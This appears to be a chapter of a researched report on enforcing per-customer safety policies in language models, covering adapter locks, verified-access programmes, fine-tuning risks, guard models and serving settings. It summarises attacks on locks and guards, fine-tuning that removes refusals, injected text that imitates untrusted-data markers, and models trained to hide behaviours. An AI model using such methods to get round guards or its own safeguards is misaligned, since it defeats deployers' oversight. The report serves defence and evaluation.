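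The scaling weakens each lock. In this example, the first adapter's correction has a norm of 0.53. If the client had only that feature locked, the same rule would have reduced the norm only from 1.0 to 0.8. The second adapter also pushes the model towards refusing, which may make up for the difference.

The researchers compared Locket's merging rule with eight existing methods, each time locking three features and leaving one open. Seven of the methods made the model refuse the open feature almost completely. The eighth left the open feature working but failed to lock the other three. Locket's rule locked all three and kept the open feature performing at its normal level.

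The result depends on τ, since too high a value brings back the unwanted refusals and too low a value lets locked features through. He and colleagues chose τ separately for each combination of features, using 100 examples from each test set, and the values ranged from 0.45 to 0.9. Tuning on test examples probably makes the results slightly better than a provider would get on new requests. A provider following the same procedure would also have to tune τ for every combination it offered, much as it would have to test PALETTE's merged pairs. Eight features allow 255 combinations.

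### What the locks block and what they cost

The models got no correct answers on locked features in any combination that He and colleagues tested. They locked one to four features, drawn from mathematics, database queries, summaries and general knowledge, on two 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models and one 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Password locking did much worse with several features. With both mathematics and database queries locked, DeepSeek's mathematics model still solved 35% of mathematics problems without the password, down from 40% before locking. On Llama, locking mathematics alone cut the score for database queries from 0.88 to 0.01. Password locking changes the model's weights, so training it to refuse one feature can damage others. Locket doesn't change those weights, and locking mathematics with it left Llama's database score at 0.92.

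Locket's own side effects are larger than the reported maximum loss of 7% suggests, because that figure is in percentage points. In the worst case, locking database queries and general knowledge lowered Llama's mathematics score by a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21, probably because the general-knowledge questions include some mathematics and the two locks overlap.

Overlap causes more trouble as the number of features grows. He and colleagues added law, history, psychology, politics and philosophy to the first three features and locked them one after another on DeepSeek's mathematics model:

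| Features locked | Highest score on any locked feature | Score on philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 (locked) |

With seven features locked, the philosophy score had fallen by 15 points, or about 31% of its starting level. The 15-point figure is the basis for the claim that Locket handles eight features with a loss of no more than 15%. The locks also began to fail. With six features locked, the model answered 12% of history questions correctly when it should have refused them all. It normally gets 54% right, so it was presumably answering about one in five.

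### Attacks on Locket

He and colleagues attacked nine locks across the three models, each with a single feature locked, and attacked password-locked versions for comparison. The ranges below are attack success rates over the nine locks:

| Class of attack | Password locking | Locket |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts filled with examples | 12% to 92% | 0% to 2% |
| Machine-optimised text | 25% to 87% | 1% to 3% |
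| Rewording by a second model, with a branching search | 55% to 94% | 2% to 3% |
| Rewording by a second model that learns strategies | 68% to 97% | 3% to 5% |

The difference is large and appears for every lock and every class of attack. It shows that an adapter can resist text attacks that defeat a simpler lock on the same model. This evidence is much stronger than that for Compliance2LoRA, which has no published attack tests.

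The password-locked models had no adversarial training, so the comparison changes two things at once and does not show that the adapter is the reason for the resistance to attack. Other researchers have combined passwords with a separate method for making refusals robust, and according to He and colleagues, that combination resists all the text attacks they consider. But with mathematics and database queries both locked, a model using that combination still solved 38% of mathematics problems, almost as many as the original model. So the adapter's clearest advantage is that a provider can combine several locks, while the resistance to attack may come mostly from the training.

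The attacks also had limits. The long prompts contained at most eight examples, which is few for an attack that works better with more examples. The other three attacks used feedback to improve their text, but they were general-purpose programs that nobody had redesigned to exploit how Locket trains or merges its adapters. The models ran without randomness, so the tests do not cover users who repeat a request to get a different answer. In a separate check with ordinary randomness and no attack, a locked feature scored up to 1%.

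A larger gap is that attacks were tested only against single locks, while most paying clients would have several features locked. He and colleagues argue that a prompt which defeats one lock will also defeat it when other locks are present, so single-lock results are an upper bound on robustness. But a provider needs to know whether a prompt that fails against a single lock also fails once merging has scaled that lock down. The researchers also applied Locket to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but they did not test attacks on it. Three locks together blocked their features completely and lowered the model's general knowledge score from 0.81 to 0.75.

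The researchers scored the attacks by refusal keywords, which can miss refusals or count other answers as refusals. A program can check answers to mathematics problems, so they could have measured how many correct solutions each attack recovered, but they measured correctness only for requests without an attack.

Finally, a locked feature differs from a safety policy because requests for it, such as a request for a database query, are easy to recognise and nearly all should get the same refusal. Whether a question about poisons breaks a policy can depend on its purpose, its detail and the rest of the conversation. Safety rules also overlap more than mathematics and summarising do, as the leakage between PALETTE's adapters showed. He and colleagues suggest using Locket to lock dangerous abilities, or to keep medical and legal advice locked until a regulator approves it, but they tested neither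 use. No independent replication of Locket or attack designed against it appears to have been published. Locket's 5% result is best read as applying to small models with one easily recognised feature locked, under attack by people without access to the weights.

### Programmes for verified users

The largest AI companies already refuse fewer requests from some customers than from others, mainly in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skills. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this strategy selective access and notes that it gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

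OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red covers advanced work such as simulating attacks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. Red customers need separate approval (OpenAI, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of them and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model. Shao reports that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to improve their security skills and to refuse less. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

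Anthropic changes the safeguards around its models instead. Classifiers block most cybersecurity work on its generally available models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, each of which loosens these classifiers. According to Anthropic's help page, organisations that use the API or an enterprise plan can apply for any level, while individuals such as independent researchers can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Shao reports that Google's Fairwind programme goes further, giving vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity guardrails.

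Approval does not remove every rule, since OpenAI still applies its usage policies and other safeguards to all Daybreak customers, and Anthropic still applies its usage policy. But approval can greatly change what a customer can get a model to do. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier model in the series, completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Someone who borrowed an approved account would get the same access as its owner without writing a hostile prompt.

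The companies therefore put much of their effort into securing accounts. OpenAI's requirements for individuals include identity verification, stricter account security and hardware security keys, which are physical devices needed to log in. A thief cannot copy such a key like a password or a secret string, but its owner can still log in and pass the model's answers to someone else. To catch that, a company has to monitor how approved customers use the model. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

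## Customers who add or train their own adapters

Account checks and adapter locks work because the provider alone decides which weights the model runs with. Some customers share that control because they can upload an adapter to the provider's servers, have the provider train one on their data, or download an open model and run it themselves.

A policy stored in an adapter is one term in a sum. When a customer adds a second adapter, each adapted layer uses

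W' = W + ΔW_policy + ΔW_customer

This arithmetic doesn't give the policy priority, so the customer's term can weaken the policy's effect. A customer who controls the serving software can leave out ΔW_policy, and further training can weaken the safety training that remains in W.

### Hosted and downloaded models

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends training examples, and the provider trains the model and runs it on its own servers. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) called such services "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails in the original models. But the provider can at least inspect the data, test the fine-tuned model and refuse to run it.

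Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds content above a set level of harm. It also tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. These categories are general, so a deployer with stricter rules has to test the model against those rules itself.

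OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. Active customers can train new models until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

None of these checks applies to a downloaded model, because its developer doesn't see the customer's data or the resulting model and has no server where it could block the model. Customers can run safety checks and repairs voluntarily, but those who want to remove the refusals will skip them.

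### Detecting hostile fine-tuning

Screening the training data misses some malicious training jobs because each example can look harmless on its own. Testing the finished model can also fail, because some models pass standard tests and give harmful answers only to requests written in a form they learned during training.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses a language model with tools to detect hostile fine-tuning. This auditor can read the training data, question the model as it was before and after training, and adapt safety tests to anything suspicious it finds. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of eight hostile and five harmless fine-tuned models, all made through OpenAI's service.

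With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the auditor detected 56.2% of hostile jobs using all its tools, compared with 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety test. The 56.2% figure is fragile because the harmless models account for only 100 audits, so a 1% rate is a single false alarm. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid that alarm cuts detection to 6.2%.

Even with a true 1% false-alarm rate, the provider would need a second check before blocking anyone. If one job in 1,000 were hostile, 100,000 jobs would include 100 hostile ones. The auditor would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs. However, Egler and colleagues attribute some of the auditor's false alarms to real weaknesses that harmless training had introduced by accident.

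### Losing refusals by accident

A customer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, using only ordinary, harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of the harmful requests, while its weakened versions answered between 34% and 84%. The requests were plain, with no attack added.

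The loss depended on the kind of data and partly on chance. Runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, varied by up to 26 points. A provider that tests one run therefore cannot assume that the next run on the same data will be as safe.

Training on a harmless subject may also weaken a model's refusals. In Cao and colleagues' study, training on mathematics problems left refusals intact in most models, including Llama-3.1-8B. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusals during training, reports a substantial loss of safety in the same Llama model after mathematics training.

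Weaker refusals could mean that the model no longer recognises harmful requests, or that it recognises them and answers anyway. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions and measured the separation with d', the measure that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for refusals:

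retention = d' in the fine-tuned model ÷ d' in the original model

At the end of the user's request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions. At the last point before the answer begins, median retention was 0.38 in the versions with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. The model still had the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less often. The researchers do not claim that the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals.

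A provider could use the reading taken just before the answer to compare versions of the same model. It ranked them fairly accurately by how much refusal they had lost, without requiring generated text or a judge. However, it does not give a refusal rate, and its values are not comparable between models. A provider could also use the reading at the end of the request in a monitor that continues to work after a customer's fine-tuning. But on requests from unfamiliar sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and median retention in the weakened versions was 0.84.

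### Side effects of steering

Some deployers want their model to refuse fewer harmless requests. They can use steering methods such as V-Steer, which adjust numerical values inside the model as it answers. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that this can also make a model easier to attack.

Steering three older open models towards compliance, using only harmless examples, made all three more vulnerable to adaptive attacks, even though the attacker could only send text and had no control over the steering. Gemma-7B refused 18% of harmless requests before steering and 1% after. The two Llama models had refused few such requests to begin with, and improved by two or three points. Steering a model to produce a particular data format, which has nothing to do with safety, also lowered its resistance to attacks.

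Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering makes a model less likely to open its answer with a refusal, which makes attacks easier. A deployer who makes a cautious model more helpful should therefore repeat the attack tests, because counting refusals of plain requests can miss a loss of resistance to attacks. It is unknown whether current models lose as much resistance.

### Adapters that are safe only alone

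A merged model can have vulnerabilities that none of its components has alone, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). A provider therefore has to test combinations as well as each adapter, as with PALETTE's merged pairs. Twenty approved adapters make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than most providers could test thoroughly. If the server lets each customer attach only one of them to a fixed policy adapter, there are 20 combinations to test.

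Locket's merging rule does not solve this problem, because it limits the strength of locks that the provider trained and does not examine what a customer's adapter does. Other researchers have designed merging methods to preserve safety. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes that most of them tested only with fixed prompts, not adaptive attacks.

### Removing the riskiest parts of an adapter

Safe Pruning LoRA tries to repair a customer's adapter after training by deleting parts of it. The method, from Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), needs no further training and no extra data. It works layer by layer:

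1. Subtract the weights of a version of the model without safety training from those of the safety-trained version. The difference shows what that training changed.
2. Find the closest match to the adapter's update ΔW within the space that this difference spans. This match is the projection PΔW.
3. Measure the distance between the two, ‖ΔW − PΔW‖.
4. Delete the adapter's update in the ten layers where the distance is greatest.

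As a simplified example, suppose that an update has only two numbers and that safety training changed only the first. The update (3, 1) projects to (3, 0), a distance of 1. The update (1, 3) projects to (1, 0), a distance of 3, so the method would delete it first.

Ao and colleagues tested the method on adapters whose training data included some harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse:

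| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2% | 25.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 23.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2% | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.3% | 70.5% | 25.6% |

Pruning hardly affected how well the models did the customer's task. It also worked on an adapter trained only on harmless data, cutting the share for Llama-2-7B from 25.2% to 4.6%.

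Gemma still failed to refuse a quarter of the requests after pruning, nearly three times its original share. Ao and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, and the models are small and old. The distance is also an indirect measure of danger, because it shows how far an update strays from the space of changes made in safety training, but not whether the update strengthens or weakens safety within that space. That training also taught the models to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate safety.

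The method is best suited to a provider or an honest customer who wants to undo accidental damage. It is meant to preserve the original model's general safety, and it cannot account for rules that a deployer keeps in a separate policy adapter.

### Adding a safety adapter afterwards

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, leave the customer's adapter whole and add a second one trained to refuse harmful requests. A setting p, between 0 and 1, divides the influence between them:

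W' = W + (1 − p)ΔW_customer + pΔW_safety

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with a customer adapter that had badly weakened its refusals. GPT-4 graded the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share with the worst grade:

| Safety adapter's share, p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the worst grade | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

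Most of the improvement came between 0.3 and 0.4, but at 0.4 the model also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues consider 0.3 more balanced, though nearly a third of the answers still got the worst grade at that setting. A provider would probably have to find a suitable value for each customer's adapter.

Raising p also shrinks the customer's adapter, so some of the improvement may come from weakening the adapter that causes the problem. The results do not separate this effect from the other effect of raising p, and they cover only one model. The method can protect a server where the provider sets p, but someone who holds the weights can set p to zero.

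### Training a model to report what changed

Repeating safety tests for every adapter takes time, so some researchers have tried asking the fine-tuned model what it learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of a model to show known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter across these copies to make each describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of that model and ask about its behaviour.

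In a test on 56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour, an investigating agent with this adapter and ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter also helped with nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in disguised form, and that customers could have made through a hosted service. For these models, a list of five guesses included the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time. False reports were common in another test, which used the adapter to find models that hide their abilities. Two such models described this behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, but other models also described it in 15.8% of theirs.

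Shenoy and colleagues mostly studied behaviours deliberately trained into a model. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues applied the idea to side effects. They collected 213 publicly shared adapters for two models and measured how each changed the model's answers to harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and violence. They then trained an introspection adapter to make the model report whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a given category. Their version processes the original model's output and the customer adapter's contribution separately, to make the difference between them easier to detect.

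The table gives the share of correct reports, alongside a probe trained on the same task and the result of always giving the most common answer:

| Model and test | Self-report | Probe | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, new adapters | 72.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, new categories | 66.9% | 64.8% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, both new | 56.3% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, new adapters | 60.6% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
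| Gemma 3 12B, new categories | 61.2% | 64.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, both new | 51.9% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

Self-report performed worst when both the adapter and the policy were new, which is the situation of a provider that receives an unfamiliar adapter and has an unusual policy. In that case, Gemma's reports were barely more accurate than always giving the same answer. On a measure that gives equal weight to the three categories (safer, riskier and unchanged), they scored 26.3, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing.

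Unlike a probe, the models can also write a longer account of how their answers changed, which a provider could use to decide where to look first. But a model's report that it has lost no safety may easily be wrong, so Yoshida and colleagues' method cannot replace testing.

### Controlling which adapters a server loads

The simplest protection on a server is to decide in advance which adapters it may use. In *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), the software company Red Hat recommends treating adapters like program code. Its advice for companies that run vLLM includes these measures:

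- Load approved adapters when the server starts, and switch off the feature that adds new ones while it runs.
- Keep the files in a private store and identify each by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, so that nobody can replace an approved file unnoticed.
- Record who trained each adapter, on which model and with what data, and sign the record.
- Require each adapter to pass hostile tests, as well as tests of its intended task, before customers can use it.
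- Let only the company's own gateway contact the model server.

Red Hat sells products that enforce several of these rules. It gives no measurements of how well they work, but the logic is sound. The limits on loading stop an outsider or a careless customer from attaching an unapproved adapter, and the digest reveals whether a file changed after approval. A valid signature shows where an adapter came from. An adapter that passes both checks can still weaken the model's refusals, and only the tests before approval can catch that.

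## Separate guard models that read the policy at run time

When a policy is in a system prompt or an adapter, the same model that answers the user also applies the policy, so a user can override it by misleading that model alone. A separate guard model adds a second check. Older guards learned a fixed list of harms in training, so changing the list meant retraining them. Newer guards receive the policy as text with every check, so one guard can handle every subset of the policies.

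### How a check works

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, built such a guard for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and databases. With a guard of this design, a check has four steps:

1. The server puts the policy for this user, a list of labelled rules, into the guard's system prompt.
2. It adds the material to be judged, between markers that label it as untrusted. This can be a request or a record of what an agent did.
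3. The guard writes a short analysis, then a verdict that lists every violated rule or states that there are none.
4. The server acts on the verdict, for example by withholding an answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces two guard models with downloadable weights, says that developers decide what, if anything, to do with the models' verdicts.

The guard checks the user's message against the policy instead of following the message as an instruction. If a user gets the main model to write something forbidden by wrapping the request in a story, a guard that checks the answer can still detect the forbidden content. The user has to get past both models, provided that the server sends every answer through the guard.

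But the guard is usually a language model too, and it reads text that the user can influence. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested models that classify articles containing planted instructions. When given explicit rules to treat the article as data, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash obeyed each planted text in at most 3 of 95 cases. GPT-6 Luna, given the same rules, obeyed one planted text in 89% of cases. That text imitated the marker that closes the untrusted region. Kimi and Qwen received the rules in the system message, while Luna received them after the question, so placement may explain some of the difference.

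The classifier in Krishna and colleagues' side network does a similar job to a guard model without being a complete second model. It uses the main model's internal values, but it cannot take a new policy as text.

### The same request under two policies

Deployers can now get ready-made policies for such guards. OpenAI released teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A deployer could apply them to teenagers' accounts and use a different policy for adults.

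Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, give the example of a healthcare startup that wants to allow general wellness explanations but not diagnostic prescriptions. Suppose that the same guard also serves a hospital, whose policy lets doctors discuss diagnoses and doses but forbids naming patients:

| Request | Hospital policy | Wellness policy |
|---|---|---|
| What usually causes knee pain in runners? | Allowed | Allowed |
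| A runner's knee swells after every run. What is the diagnosis, and what dose of painkiller should she take? | Allowed | Blocked: no diagnostic prescriptions |

The second request is identical in both columns, so the guard can get both verdicts right only by reading the policy.

### Guards that ignore the supplied policy

Some guards apply the idea of harm they learned in training instead of the policy they are given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this by deleting from each policy only the rules that a piece of content violated. The content was then allowed, so the verdict should have changed to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to read policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. The test may overstate how well Qwen3-4B follows policies, because it tended to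 label content safe anyway. But merely reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%.

Image guards have the same weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired images with policies that required opposite verdicts, and gave a guard credit only if it got both right. A guard that always gave the same verdict would score 0 out of 100, and one that guessed at random would score about 25. GuardReasoner-VL-3B scored 3.2, but its F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 59.2. The researchers' own 7-billion-parameter guard, trained on such pairs, scored 72.1.

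A guard with a fixed list of harms may keep blocking content that the deployer has permitted and miss content that only this deployer forbids. Feng and colleagues tested several guards on DynaBench, where each conversation comes with its own custom rules. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which has a fixed list, caught fewer than 2% of the violations, although it received the rules as context.

### AdaGuard

Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard to read the policy, using 10,939 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples changed the policy but kept the agent's actions the same, while others changed the actions but kept the policy. The researchers also reordered and relabelled the rules so that the guard could not rely on their position.

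They then used reinforcement learning to reward the guard for naming the right rules. A completely correct list earns 1. For an imperfect list in the correct order, the reward is

overlap = 2 × correctly named rules ÷ (rules named + rules violated)

reward = −0.5 + 1.25 × overlap

If the guard names rules 2 and 5 when the agent broke only rule 2, the overlap is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and the reward is about 0.33. If the guard reports no violation, the reward is −0.5. This stage raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy only slightly from 89.9%, so most of that accuracy came from the training examples.

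The table shows the final results for that model. The last column follows from the published precision and recall.

| Test | Correct verdicts | Violations caught | Compliant cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSafety | 89.3% | 82.6% | 4% |
| DynaBench | 71.8% | 73.0% | 29% |

AdaptiveSafety is the researchers' own test, built the same way as the training data. False alarms were about seven times as common on DynaBench, which other researchers built. DynaGuard-8B, by contrast, scored higher on DynaBench (80.1%) than on AdaptiveSafety (64.1%). A deployer with an unusual policy should therefore expect lower accuracy than a guard's best published figure.

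AdaGuard was less reliable at naming the violated rules than at detecting a violation. On AdaptiveSafety, it listed them completely and correctly in 76.6% of cases. A deployer who used its verdict to explain a block to a customer would sometimes cite the wrong rule.

### Latent Policy Guardrail

Step-by-step reasoning helps a guard apply a long policy, but it delays every answer. Li and colleagues designed Latent Policy Guardrail to avoid most of that delay. An ordinary reasoning guard writes out what the user wants and which rules apply before it gives a verdict. Latent Policy Guardrail replaces this written analysis with ten internal steps, four for the user's intent and six for the policy. At each step, the model feeds its internal values back in as the next input. In training, it learned to arrive at the same internal values as a model that had reasoned in text. It writes out only the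 verdict and the numbers of any violated rules.

The guard averaged 84.5% accuracy over two tests and took 748 milliseconds per case. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning averaged 71.1% and took 8,383 milliseconds, about 11 times as long.

That average combines two different results. The guard scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, where a single rule decides each case, but only 72.2% on a harder version of DynaBench, in which Li and colleagues shuffled some policies and deleted the violated rules from others. DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the same version. The guard's training data included examples from both collections, so neither result shows how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of policy.

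### Several policies at once

A deployer may want a guard to check one message against several policies together. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test of this. A model got credit for a message only if its labels were right for every policy supplied:

| Model | Messages with every label correct |
|---|---|
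| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal guard | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without guard training | 32.5% |

The scoring is strict because a guard must judge every policy correctly. If it judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on each one is unknown, but a deployer who combines policies in one check can expect at least one wrong label on many messages.

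OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform these guards on complex risks. The guards are also slow. For its own products, the company uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so users don't have to wait.

Longer reasoning does not necessarily improve a guard model's performance. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b for *AdaGuard*, a Capital One project unrelated to Feng and colleagues' guard of the same name. On policies held out from the researchers' own training data, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 86.7 with low reasoning effort and 77.7 with high effort. Across all their tests, high effort raised its average time per case from 8 seconds to 63.

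*Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant policy from an editable tree and then checks the content against it, in an average of 240 milliseconds. It selected the right policy 93.1% of the time. In the other cases, it may have judged the content by the wrong rules.

### False blocks when violations are rare

Many of these tests contain about as many violations as compliant cases, but violations make up a much smaller share of the requests most products receive. If 1% of 100,000 requests break the policy, and a guard judges both kinds of request correctly 90% of the time, it blocks 900 of the 1,000 violations and 9,900 of the 99,000 compliant requests. Only 900 of its 10,800 blocks, or about 8%, are correct.

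The table applies some published error rates to the same made-up traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guard in commercial use, blocks at most 1% of compliant requests and allows at most 2% of violations, according to its developers, and the table uses these upper limits.

| Guard | Violations blocked | Compliant requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate on both kinds | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
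| AdaGuard-4B, rates from AdaptiveSafety | 826 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| AdaGuard-4B, rates from DynaBench | 730 | about 29,000 | 2% |
| Persona Guardrail, at its reported limits | 980 | 990 | 50% |

AdaGuard would probably do better than this on ordinary traffic, because test designers favour difficult cases. But when violations are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more to users than overall accuracy.

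Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of an agent's permitted actions, and its errors are independent, a task with 15 actions has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard on recorded tasks of about that length and counted a task as blocked if the guard stopped any part of it. The guard blocked 12 of the 18 harmless tasks.

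### Tests of deliberate evasion

A guard can apply changing policies accurately to ordinary content and still fail when someone tries to evade it. Feng and colleagues did not test AdaGuard against evasion. Li and colleagues tested their guard on HarmBench, a fixed set of harmful requests, and it reached an F1 of 96.4, but those requests were not written to evade that guard.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard against jailbreaks and conflicting instructions, but only as a chatbot, a use it advises against. In one test, the user's message tried to make the model produce a phrase the system message forbade. The smaller guard resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. OpenAI considers such robustness less important in a guard because it recommends the models only for internal use. But end users write much of the text a guard reads, so this weakness could also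 matter when the model is used as a guard.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested guards on stored answers that other models had given under known attacks. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard correctly judged 98% of 50 answers produced by one adaptive attack, and averaged 82% over eight datasets. This shows that a guard can catch harmful answers after an attack has defeated the main model. However, the attacks were not designed to hide the answers from a guard.

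Shang and colleagues came closest to testing a real override attempt. A language model played the attacker and wrote requests meant to make an agent break its policy, for example by transferring more money than the limit allowed. It could not change the policy. The guard examined each action that the agent proposed before the action ran. These are the results for kinds of scenario that also appeared in training:

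| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Guard after ten rounds of training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The trained guard stopped more attacks than the prompt did and interfered with slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The untrained guard flagged 96.7% of the forbidden actions, almost the same share as the trained one, but it often recommended verification instead of a block, and those actions ran in the test. When Shang and colleagues counted every recommendation to verify as a block, the trained guard still did better on both measures.

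Each round of training used new attacks, but the final test used fixed ones, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more than 8.2% of the time. Users can also approximate a guard's rules by sending many requests and studying the responses. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) proposes countering this by watching for probing patterns, withholding or obscuring answers to suspicious requests, and changing the guard's rules over time.

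## Serving settings that decide which policy a request gets

A guard model or policy adapter protects only the requests that pass through it. The serving platform selects those requests using its own records and the options in each request. If the platform accepts a request with no policy attached, the caller can avoid the policy without any clever wording.

### The path of a request

Platforms differ in detail, but a typical request goes through six steps:

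1. The server checks the credential sent with the request, such as an API key, to establish which account is calling.
2. It checks whether that account may use the options in the request.
3. It selects the model, any adapter and the filters.
4. The filters check the input.
5. The model generates an answer.
6. The filters check the answer, and the server delivers it or withholds it.

At step 3, the server can take the policy from a record tied to the account, as Locket does, or from a field in the request. Callers can avoid the policy if that field is optional, and can choose a different one if the server accepts any valid name. A policy named in the request is therefore secure only if step 2 rejects requests that omit it or name a different one.

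The caller is usually the deployer's software, which fills in every field except the text of the user's message. End users can reach the other fields only if the deployer makes a mistake, such as copying a user-controlled value into one of them or storing the credential in an app on users' phones. The deployer's programmers can most easily leave out a policy, and may do so just by forgetting it. A large company with many teams therefore wants a way to make the policy compulsory.

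### Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, run by Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives companies access to models from many developers. A Bedrock guardrail is a named set of filters for things like harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words and personal information. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a caller can select a guardrail by giving its ID and version in the request, and Bedrock then checks both the prompt and the answer.

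By default, a caller could also leave the guardrail out. The monitoring company Datadog sells a security product that flags any access rule that lets people call Bedrock models without requiring a guardrail, as described in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*.

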